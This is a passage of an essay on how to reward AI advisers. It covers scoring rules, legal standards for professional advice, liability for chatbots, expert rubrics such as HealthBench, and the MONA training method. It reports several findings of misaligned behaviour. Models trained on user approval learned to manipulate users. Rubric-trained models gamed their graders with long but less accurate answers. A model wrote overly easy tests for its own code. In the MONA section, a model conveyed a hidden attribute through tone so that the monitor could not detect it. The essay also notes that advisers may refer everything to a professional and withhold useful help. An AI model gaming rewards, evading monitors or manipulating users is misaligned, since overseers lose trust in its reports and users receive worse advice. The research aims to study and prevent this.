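The term 1 − q(1 − q) measures how predictable the chosen plan is, so rewarding accuracy also rewards the adviser for steering people towards predictable options. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) gives an extreme case in which the best option is equally likely to lead to any of *m* outcomes and another option is certain to end badly. Under a version of Brier's rule, an adviser who forecasts honestly earns 1/*m* for recommending the best option and 1 for recommending the bad one.

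Using several forecasters doesn't remove the problem. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which run a separate prediction market for each option and cancel the bets on options not chosen. Traders earn money by improving on the previous forecast. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecast is a 2/3 chance of a profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

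If she corrects the solar forecast, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing, because her correction is never tested. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and she expects to gain 2/9 of a point. She therefore gains by getting the company to choose the investment that the market had overrated.

Othman and Sandholm pointed out this problem in 2010. According to Chen and colleagues, Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision maker always picks an option with certainty, no scoring rule gives an expert a strict incentive to forecast every option honestly. For decisions with only a good and a bad outcome, they found rules with a weaker guarantee. Under these rules, the expert does best when the decision maker takes the option the expert considers most likely to succeed. The expert forecasts that option honestly but may misstate the chances of the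 others.

In Chen and colleagues' remedy, the decision maker chooses at random, giving every option at least a small chance, and divides the score by the probability of the option chosen. An option with a 5% chance is scored only one time in twenty, but its score is multiplied by twenty, so the adviser's average score is the same as if the decision maker had tested every forecast. In the shop owner's case, an honest adviser then has an expected score of 0.76 + 0.95 = 1.71. Calling A hopeless lowers the expected score for A to 0.40 and the total to 1.35.

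Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market needs this randomness to be strictly proper. The requirement is slightly looser for a single expert, because certain forecasts may rule an option out, but Chen and colleagues think this exception is unlikely to be useful in practice.

This remedy lowers the owner's chance of success. If she chooses B one time in twenty, her overall chance falls from 60% to about 57%, and she has to go through with a plan she expects to fail. If she reduces B's chance to one in a hundred, the adviser's score on B is multiplied by a hundred, which makes the reward extremely noisy. The developer of an AI adviser also cannot normally randomize its users' choices. Those choices vary anyway, but to use that variation the developer would need to know how likely each user was to choose each option.

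### Paying a share of the result

An alternative is to give the adviser a share of what the person gains. An adviser paid 10% of the profit does best by recommending the option with the highest expected profit, and the owner can always follow that recommendation. Chen and colleagues show that a suitable reward of this general kind exists for any decision maker who maximises expected value.

Oesterheld and Conitzer asked which rewards lead an expert to recommend the best option and forecast its result honestly, when the decision maker always follows the recommendation. They found that every such reward amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's utility. If the price rises with each share, the expert keeps buying until the next one costs more than she thinks it is worth. The number she buys reveals her estimate of the expected utility.

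In the shop owner's case, a small change to the accuracy score is enough. Adding one point for success gives

1 − (y − p)² + y = 1 + 2py − p².

In effect, an adviser who forecasts p receives one point and buys 2p shares for a total of p² points, and each share pays one point if the plan succeeds. An honest forecast for a plan with success probability q now earns 1 + q² on average. The adviser therefore expects 1.36 points for plan A and about 1.00 for plan B, and no longer gains by steering the owner to B. If the bonus were smaller than one point, the adviser would still earn more from some hopeless plans than from slightly better ones.

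The result also implies that, apart from the recommendation itself, such a reward can strictly encourage the expert to report only one thing honestly about the recommended option's consequences, namely their expected utility. If the reward also depends on accuracy about the spread of results or the chance of a particular side effect, the expert has a reason to recommend options for which these are easy to predict. Patients often want to know such things, so a trainer would have to check this part of the advice in another way, for example against records of earlier patients.

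Paying the adviser a share of the result gives the right incentive but doesn't measure the adviser's contribution. The adviser gets the share even if the owner would have chosen plan A anyway. Oesterheld and Conitzer find a similar problem with several experts. In the general case, a strictly proper reward pays something on average even to an expert whose information turns out to be worthless to the decision maker. It also cannot let any expert profit when the project fails. Subtracting what the owner would have earned without advice would make the share measure the adviser's contribution and leave the incentive intact, but nobody observes that amount.

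A share may also be too small to make research worthwhile for the adviser. If an enquiry would be worth $1,000 to the owner and cost the adviser $100, an adviser with a 5% share would gain only $50 from it and so would not make it. An AI adviser could face the same trade-off if its training penalised long conversations. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer look for payments that encourage experts to gather useful information without overpaying them, when the person paying never learns what the information cost.

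An adviser may also have a stake in the decision. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* shows that such an expert usually has a reason to misreport, and proposes compensating her for what she loses when the decision goes against her interests. An AI adviser whose training also rewarded sales would have such a stake.

### The incentive to change the person

Rewarding an adviser with a share of the result automatically accounts for uptake. An adviser rewarded with the patient's average health would recommend treatment B over treatment A, because so few people complete A. But it could earn more by changing how patients behave. Suppose a truthful explanation of why the full course matters would raise completion of A from 40% to 60%, and an exaggerated warning would raise it to 90%. A would be worth 4 with the explanation and 8.5 with the warning, so the adviser would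 earn more by exaggerating.

The warning makes patients healthier on average, but some of them would have refused the treatment had they known the truth, and the reward does not account for this. The danger is greater when the reward depends on the person's own tastes or opinions, because the adviser can then increase the reward by changing them. In experiments, language models trained on users' approval have learned to manipulate users.

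*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove this incentive. It starts with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects. According to an earlier theorem, such a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the system's action through that variable to the reward.

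Some variables are what they call delicate, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for them and easy to do harm by influencing them deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example. The proposal is to leave the delicate variable alone in the world but cut the path through it when calculating the reward:

1. Choose a default action, ā.
2. Work out what value the delicate variable Z would have taken after the default action. Call this value Z(ā).
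3. Score each possible action a by the reward it would have brought if Z had taken the value Z(ā).

Suppose a news service earns a point for every minute of reading. Article X holds a reader for 5 minutes today and makes her views more extreme, which adds 4 minutes tomorrow. Article Y holds her for 7 minutes and leaves her views unchanged. Under an ordinary reward, X scores 9 and Y scores 7. If the default is to show her nothing and her views are the delicate variable, Y still scores 7 under the path-specific reward, but X scores only 5 because the minutes gained by changing her views are left out.

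The system no longer has a reason to change her views, but it may still change them as a side effect. If Y held her for only 4 minutes, the service would show her X because X itself would hold her longer, and this would make her more extreme. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say that proving stability is an open problem.

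Calculating the reward is also difficult, because experiments alone cannot identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step. An experiment can measure how long people read tomorrow after seeing X today, but not how long they would have read if they had seen X and kept the views they would have had without it. To estimate the latter, the developer needs a causal model of the reader.

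Advice raises a more basic objection. A recommender can please a reader without changing her mind, but an adviser that only talks affects the outcome by changing what someone believes and then does. If the developer treats all of the person's beliefs as delicate, the theorem implies that no path remains from the advice to the reward, so every answer, including silence, gets the same score. Choosing a plain statement of the facts as the default doesn't help, because every other answer would still score the same.

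The developer could instead cut only the paths that run through the patient's values and her trust in the adviser, treating those as delicate but not her beliefs about the treatment. The adviser would then have no incentive to flatter her or change her values, but it would still have an incentive to exaggerate, because the truthful explanation and the false warning both work by changing her beliefs about the treatment. They differ in how the adviser changes a belief, which a diagram with a single variable for that belief cannot represent. It is also not obvious that values should always be off limits, since a good doctor may help a patient work out what she cares about.

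Another possibility is to keep rewarding outcomes but also penalize false statements. This would rule out the exaggerated warning, provided someone could check the statements. But an adviser could still scare patients into completing the treatment by telling them only the most frightening truths.

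## How law and the professions judge advice

An adviser may breach a legal duty by frightening a patient with carefully chosen truths, even if she tells no lies. Courts have judged professional advisers for well over a century, usually after something has gone badly wrong, but a bad result alone doesn't make an adviser liable. A client who sues for negligence must prove that the adviser fell below the standard of care, the level of skill and diligence the law requires, and that this failure caused a loss. Judges assess the adviser's conduct by what she knew or should have known at the time, and use later events to decide whether she owes damages and how much.

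### What a competent adviser would have done

The English test for professional negligence comes from a claim that John Bolam, a psychiatric patient, lost in 1957. MDDUS, a doctors' defence organisation, recounts in *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus* that he fractured his pelvis during electroconvulsive therapy. He blamed his doctor for failing to give him a muscle relaxant, restrain him or warn him of the risks. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors in the field accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. Courts use the same test for negligence in all professions, according to isurv's reference page for surveyors, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*.

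The test applies at the time of the decision. In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1985), doctors performed an exploratory operation on a woman who turned out to have tuberculosis, and the operation damaged a nerve to her vocal cords. Lord Scarman held that the decision to operate was proper if a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted it at the time, even if it later emerged that she had never needed the operation.

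The Bolam test would be a crude reward for advice because it only sets a minimum. Two advisers can recommend opposite treatments and both pass if each treatment has respectable support, so a trainer can't use the test to decide which answer is better.

It also lets the profession set its own minimum standard. The House of Lords limited this freedom in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a case about Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old who suffered brain damage after his breathing failed in hospital. Lord Browne-Wilkinson wrote in the leading judgment that a judge may reject a body of professional opinion if it can't withstand logical analysis, even when distinguished experts hold it, though he expected this to happen very seldom.

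American courts have also traditionally relied on customary practice. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics whose summaries of the law influence courts, approved its first restatement devoted to medical malpractice (*Torts*, 2024). The new standard is the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances (quoted in Epocrates, *Malpractice*, 2025). Aaron, Robertson and King explain in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) that juries may now find that a customary practice falls short, and that courts can give weight to evidence-based guidelines. Each state decides whether to adopt the change, and Aaron and colleagues expect many courts to keep relying on prevailing practice for now.

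### What the person advised has to know

A doctor can recommend a defensible treatment and still advise badly. *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, decided by the UK Supreme Court in 2015, concerned a pregnant woman with diabetes who had a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. She had told her obstetrician she was anxious about the delivery, but the obstetrician did not mention the risk, because she believed most women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean section and that this was against their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he suffered severe injuries.

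The court held that the Bolam test does not govern what a doctor must tell a patient, because medical skill can establish how large a risk is but not which risks a particular person is willing to run. A doctor must therefore take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risk and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would.

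The importance of a risk can't be judged by its percentage alone. The court cited an Australian case in which an operation carried a small risk of blindness in one eye and the patient was already blind in the other. That risk mattered more to her than it would to someone who could see with both eyes.

The court described the doctor's advisory role as a dialogue that should leave the patient understanding her condition, the likely benefits and risks of the treatment, and the alternatives. A doctor cannot meet this duty by reciting every possible complication, "bombarding" the patient with technical information, or getting her signature on a form. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, lets a doctor recommend an option but not pressure the patient to accept it. A warning chosen to frighten her would fail these standards even if it were entirely true.

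Professional judgment still determines which alternatives are worth discussing. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist had not offered a patient anti-inflammatory drugs because she did not think them appropriate for him, and he later died. The UK Supreme Court applied the Bolam test to decide whether the drugs were a reasonable alternative. But Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) notes that a doctor who has identified several reasonable treatments can't mention only the one she prefers.

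A trainer could copy this division of labour. Clinicians would judge whether the options and risks in an answer were medically sound, and people in the patient's position would judge whether the answer gave them the information they needed to choose.

### Prudence and loyalty in finance

Luck affects results even more in financial advice than in medicine. Many advisers owe a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with loyalty and care for the person they advise. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) imposes a strict version on those who manage American company pension plans. They must act solely in the interest of the plan's members, with the care, skill and diligence that a prudent person familiar with such matters would use "under the circumstances then prevailing".

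Federal courts judge prudence by the managers' conduct, not by investment results. They ask whether the managers investigated the investment, compared it with alternatives and understood the expert advice they received. In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that managers also have a continuing duty to monitor investments and remove imprudent ones.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the equivalent duties of investment advisers in a 2019 interpretation of the Investment Advisers Act. An adviser must have a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives and must investigate an investment well enough not to base advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information, so she can't use her failure to ask questions as an excuse. Recommending the cheapest product without further analysis doesn't meet the duty of care.

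Under the duty of loyalty, an adviser must not put her own interests ahead of the client's. If she has a conflict of interest, she must disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

### From a breach to a loss

A careless process can lead to the same decision as a careful one. When RJR Nabisco split up in 1999, the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds decided in a meeting of at most an hour to remove Nabisco shares from its employees' pension plan. The shares had fallen sharply, and they rose sharply soon after the plan sold them. The courts found that the company had breached its duty by failing to investigate. In *Tatum v. RJR Pension Investment Committee* (2014), an appeals court then required the company to prove that a prudent manager *would* have made the same decision, not just that one could have. The company proved this at the retrial and owed the employees nothing.

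Claims about advice also require reliance, the law's version of uptake. This means that the client acted on the advice or would have acted differently with better advice. In *Montgomery*, the court had to decide whether the mother would have chosen a caesarean section if she had known of the risk. The trial judge suspected that hindsight had affected her testimony. The Supreme Court relied mainly on the obstetrician, who had testified that she did not mention the risk because women in this position would choose surgery. Evidence about how similar people respond can be better than the client's own account of what she would have done.

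*Bolitho* shows how hard the counterfactual becomes when it involves another professional decision. A doctor breached her duty by not coming when nurses called her. She said that even if she had come, she would not have put a tube into the boy's airway, which was the only measure that would have saved him. The claim could still have succeeded if not inserting the tube would have been negligent, because a doctor can't escape liability by saying that she would have made a second mistake. But the courts accepted expert evidence that not inserting the tube was defensible, and the claim failed.

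Courts normally decide causation on the balance of probabilities. A 51% chance that the breach caused the loss counts as certainty, and a 49% chance counts as nothing. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, and the delay in treating his cancer cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three to two, since he would probably not have survived that long anyway. Many American states would instead pay for the loss of a chance, and the American Law Institute's restatement has a section on the subject. The usual formula is

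damages = (chance before − chance after) × full damages,

which would give the patient 17% of the full amount.

Of a hundred patients like him, 58 would die within ten years with prompt treatment, and 75 die after the delay. If the delay saves nobody, the doctor's mistake causes 17 deaths. Under the balance of probabilities he pays for none of them, because the probability that the delay caused any particular death is 17/75, or about 23%. If he instead pays a loss-of-chance award of 17% of full damages for each of the 75 deaths, he pays for the equivalent of about 13. He would have to pay 23% for each to cover all 17. Loss-of-chance awards thus resemble a reward based on average effects.

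The House of Lords has relaxed the rules on causation to protect a patient's right to choose. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a surgeon did not warn a woman of a 1–2% risk of serious harm, which then happened. The trial judge did not find that she would have refused the operation permanently, and the risk would have been the same on another day. As Judge Hughes explains in *Crossman v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust*, the Lords still allowed her claim, by three to two, so that there would be a remedy for breach of the duty to warn. The Lords thus valued informed choice in a way that no measure of the patient's health would capture.

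### Which losses belong to the adviser

Even when bad advice leads to a client's loss, the adviser may not have to pay for all of it. Lord Hoffmann gave the example of a mountaineer who asks a doctor about his knee. The doctor carelessly says the knee is fit, so the mountaineer goes on a climb he would otherwise have cancelled and suffers an injury unrelated to his knee. The doctor is not liable for that injury.

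The example comes from *South Australia Asset Management Corporation v York Montague* (1997), known as SAAMCO, which concerned valuers who overvalued property before a crash. Suppose a lender advances £800,000 on a building that a careless valuer puts at £1,000,000 and that is really worth £700,000. The market collapses, the borrower defaults, and the building sells for £400,000. Ignoring interest, the lender has lost £400,000 on a loan it would never have made had it known the true value. The valuer ordinarily owes

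min(actual loss, stated value − true value) = min(£400,000, £300,000) = £300,000.

The lender bears the remaining £100,000 because it chose to take the risk of a falling market. In *BPE Solicitors v Hughes-Holland*, Lord Sumption (2017) quotes the trial judge's reason that an adviser on one risk should not become "the underwriter of the entire venture".

Under the SAAMCO rule, people who advised on what to do were responsible for all the foreseeable consequences, while people who supplied information were not. The distinction proved hard to apply. In the UK Supreme Court's *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), auditors had wrongly told a small lender that it could use hedge accounting. The lender relied on this advice to buy long-term interest-rate swaps, and paid over £32 million to get out of them when the error came to light. The court asked what risk the advice was meant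 to address. The advice was meant to establish whether the lender could use hedge accounting for its business model within the rules on regulatory capital, so the auditors were liable for the cost of leaving the swaps. The court halved the damages because the lender had carried out its plan too ambitiously.

The UK Supreme Court applied this approach to medicine on the same day, in *Khan v Meadows* (2021). A doctor had wrongly led a woman to believe that she did not carry the gene for haemophilia. Her son was born with haemophilia and, by coincidence, autism. She would have ended the pregnancy had she known about the haemophilia, so the mistake was a cause of the costs of both conditions. The doctor had to pay only the costs of the haemophilia. The parties had agreed these at £1.6 million, compared with £9 million for both conditions, according to Gatehouse Chambers' *What is the scope of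 duty in clinical and other professional negligence*.

A trainer could borrow the scope-of-duty rule and score an adviser only on the risks it was asked about. If a shop owner asks whether a lease is legally sound and a flood later ruins her, the adviser's reward should perhaps not fall. This would remove a lot of noise from the reward. However, the SAAMCO calculation compares the client's actual position with where she would have been had the advice been *true*, and that comparison doesn't measure the effect of the advice. If a doctor wrongly told a thousand people with unfit knees that they were fit to climb, more people would go up mountains and more would have accidents of every kind, including ones unrelated to their knees. The rule excludes those unrelated accidents for reasons of fairness, and a reward based on it would miss them too.

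### Objections to the legal standard

The oldest complaint is that a whole profession can be wrong. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs with no working radios to receive weather warnings lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. Few tug companies supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole trade may be slow to adopt a useful device. *Bolitho* and the new American restatement give courts a similar power to reject medical custom.

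Courts can also make professional customs worse by overruling them. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held two eye doctors negligent for not testing a young woman for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40, of whom about one in 25,000 had the disease. The judges called the test simple and harmless, but if it gave a false alarm in even 5% of healthy people, doctors would have to follow up about 1,250 false alarms for every case found. To overrule a custom sensibly, a court needs data about everyone the new rule will affect, but the case before it concerns one injured patient.

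Another objection is that reviewers can't disregard how a case ended. For *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which patients had come to harm. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other, and each reviewer saw only one version. The severity of the injury significantly affected the ratings in 15 of the 21 cases. The share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one.

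The students who judged doctors more harshly after a patient's death were laypeople, but these reviewers were experts judging their own specialty. Malpractice trials depend on such experts, and a court can hardly hide from them that someone was hurt. A developer can hide the outcome from its reviewers. It can also sample conversations at random, whereas courts see only the fraction of bad advice that leads to an injury and a lawsuit.

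A third worry is that advisers will protect themselves at the client's expense. A doctor bears some of the consequences of a missed diagnosis but almost none of the consequences of an unnecessary scan. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied the American military health system, where active-duty patients treated at military hospitals could not sue but other patients could. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Some of the care doctors gave under threat of liability therefore seems not to have helped patients.

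The judges in *Montgomery* considered this danger and replied that patients who understand the risks and make their own choice may be less inclined to sue. They offered no data for this but said respect for patients' dignity required the duty in any case. The reply is weaker for an AI adviser that refers every question to a professional. Such an adviser would rarely say anything a court could fault, so a trainer using legal standards would also have to penalise answers that withhold help the person could have used.

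### Who answers for an AI adviser

An AI system can't owe a duty or pay damages, so courts apply these rules to the people and companies behind it. A doctor who passes on a system's recommendation is still held to the ordinary standard of care. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable after its website's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was easy to decide because the airline's written policy gave the correct answer and the loss was the difference in fares.

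Financial regulation covers automated advice by regulating the firm that provides it. The SEC holds registered "robo-advisers", which manage portfolios by algorithm, to the same fiduciary duty as human advisers. In 2023 it proposed requiring firms to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in their predictive software, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025. It is less clear how the fiduciary duty applies to a general-purpose chatbot that discusses someone's savings.

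Recent American state laws mostly regulate who may give advice and how they present it. An August 2025 Illinois law bars companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, and bars therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions. Both bans apply regardless of the quality of the AI's advice. A California law in force since January 2026 bars AI products from implying that their health advice comes from a licensed professional. Another California law prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, although they can still dispute causation on other grounds.

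In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the best-known American lawsuit over a chatbot's words, a mother claimed that a companion chatbot had contributed to her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case proceed and treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a court could rule on the quality of the chatbot's words.

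The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI systems. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court must presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a shop owner who lost her savings by following an AI system's advice would have to rely on national contract or negligence law.

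## Expert rubrics as a reward for AI advice

A developer can turn professional standards into a training signal by asking experts to write a rubric of weighted criteria for each question. A second language model, the grader, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the weighted total becomes the reward.

### A question with its rubric

Suppose a mother writes that her six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C. She asks whether to give the baby some medicine and see how she is in the morning. Doctors want to examine a feverish baby this young without delay, since fever can be the only sign of a serious infection. A short rubric might score three possible answers like this:

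| Criterion | Points | "Go to hospital now" | "Wait until morning" | General tips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to have the baby examined urgently | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains that fever is more dangerous at this age | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Lists warning signs | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Reminds her to keep feeding the baby | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
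| Advises medicine and waiting | −6 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Total | | 12 | 2 | 12 |

The usual formula, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives it, is

score = points earned / sum of the positive points,

and a negative total counts as zero. The first answer scores 12/20, or 60%. The second scores 10%, and would have scored 40% without the negative criterion. The third answer also scores 60%, although it never tells the mother to have the baby examined.

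Training favours answers that score above the average for the same question, so here it would reinforce the first and third answers equally.

### HealthBench and its successors

The best-known medical rubrics are in HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote tens of thousands of criteria, an average of about 11 per conversation according to *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026).

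OpenAI checked its grader, GPT-4.1, against 60,896 physician judgments. It measured agreement by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 when it repeated the check on a sample. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but score only about 0.44. The check covered 34 criteria that many conversations share and left out the criteria written for a single conversation, which make up most of HealthBench.

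GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but that agreement was not very strong. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians split in 22.5% of cases, most of which had only two graders. Differences in how strict individual physicians were explained little of this disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times higher when the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant context, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Even so, missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

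HealthBench Professional (2026) has 525 cases, which OpenAI selected from 15,079 conversations with clinicians, according to *MDIA* (2026). Its score corrects for answer length. PhysicianBench tests AI systems working in a simulated patient record, and combines rubrics with programs that check whether the system took the required actions (*InclusionMed*, 2026). *ClinConsensus* (2026) presents a similar benchmark for Chinese medical models. PRBench and ProfBench apply expert rubrics to professional fields such as law and finance.

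### Training on rubrics

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Writing rubrics for 20,000 medical questions would have taken experts a long time, so GPT-4o wrote them from reference answers. The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Their best method improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% over training in which the grader gave each answer a single mark from 1 to 10.

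They then compared several training methods using HealthBench's own questions:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall mark | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, grader sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, from a reference answer | 35.9% |

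In the three rubric methods, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single score. Physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics that a model wrote from a good answer, which suggests that the expertise in a rubric can come from the answer.

In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both in training and in the final test, so some of the gain could reflect answers that it wrongly accepts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which Gunjal co-wrote, describes an experiment in which a model was trained with the same grader and three stronger models checked the grader's marks. Early in training, all three rejected 39% of the medical criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. By the end, they rejected 65%. The grader often accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. With a stronger grader,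 the share they rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

Even accurate grading didn't guarantee better answers. The three judge models favoured the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but favoured the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, about 90% of the weight was for including something, and under 9% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. Even when experts can list what a good answer should contain, they can't list every way it could be wrong.

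*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports an even larger decline. Training on medical rubrics raised a small model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the shared physician criteria, which the researchers kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The shared criteria include whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The trained model answered the one-sentence message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the shared criteria that applied.

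The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training, when they edited the model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

Their remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only when an answer meets every criterion in a group. In the fever example, the first two criteria and the ban on waiting could form one group worth 18 points, and the three tips another worth 8. "Go to hospital now" would then score 18/26, or 69%, and the general tips would score 31%. In the experiment, this method raised the score on the shared criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Changing the weights didn't help, and shortening the answers helped very little.

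Training the model to imitate good example answers brought its score to 66.3 and improved its HealthBench results about as much as the grouped rubrics did, though it did worse on a medical exam. Gunjal and colleagues had found imitation the weakest method, perhaps because they used different example answers. In both studies of rubric failures, language models, not clinicians, judged the answers, so it would be worth having doctors confirm the decline.

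### Errors that no criterion covers

Farrow and colleagues planted one medical error in each of many otherwise unchanged answers and graded both versions. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample, and in about 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. On all three benchmarks, the most common result was that both versions got the same score, including in one example where the error was a hundredfold overdose.

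HealthBench's rubrics ranked the original answer above the faulty one about 60% of the time (counting a tie as half), compared with 50% for guessing. HealthBench Professional, with only about two criteria per question, did little better than guessing. The rubrics often covered mistakes their writers could anticipate, such as telling someone with an emergency to wait. They were much worse at catching wrong doses, even though the reviewers agreed these were serious.

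Farrow and colleagues also checked each claim in an answer against web searches. Among tied pairs, this caught about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified the originals.

### Rewarding each step

Advice often takes a whole conversation, so a developer may want to reward each reply separately, which researchers call process supervision. It avoids penalising sound replies for an earlier mistake, and it can penalise a correct conclusion reached by bad reasoning. But someone has to judge every step, and a good step gets no reward if the judge doesn't see its value.

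Step-by-step rewards still leave a loophole, because ordinary reinforcement learning also credits each step with the rewards that come after it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a model that reviewed invented loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

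The model learned to convey the applicant's nationality through its tone without the monitor detecting it. It described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh, and then rejected the English applicant.

MONA, a method from Google DeepMind, stops later rewards from flowing back to earlier steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two methods choose an action to maximise different sums:

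ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards
MONA: reward now + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the consequences, of how useful the step will be later. In the loan experiment, a model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality. In another experiment, a model wrote tests for its own code and earned a reward for passing them. Ordinary training produced tests that were too easy. MONA earned less reward, but its code did better on independent tests.

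The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. When Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the loan decision, the hidden signals reappeared. This is an argument against Liang and colleagues' proposal to show graders the simulated consequences of advice.

An adviser trained with MONA would have no incentive to steer someone over several replies towards a result that the overseer didn't foresee. It would also never learn to give good advice that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. If the overseer is mistaken about what helps people, the results of the advice won't correct the mistake, though the overseer could still learn from published trials.

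MONA doesn't prevent misconduct within a single reply, such as flattery. An exaggerated health warning would still earn a reward if the overseer approved of it. Farquhar and colleagues see the method as preparation for AI systems whose plans people can't follow, and don't recommend it for current systems.

### Experts compare AI advice with Reddit's

Experts can also judge whole answers without a rubric. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. For each request, they collected the top-voted reply, another highly rated reply, and answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Without knowing the sources, 161 raters scored the replies on six qualities and ranked them.

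The raters preferred both models to the top-voted Reddit replies. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on every quality except sycophancy, the tendency to please the person instead of giving objective guidance. But the two models' rankings did not differ significantly, so the study is weak evidence that GPT-4o gave better advice.

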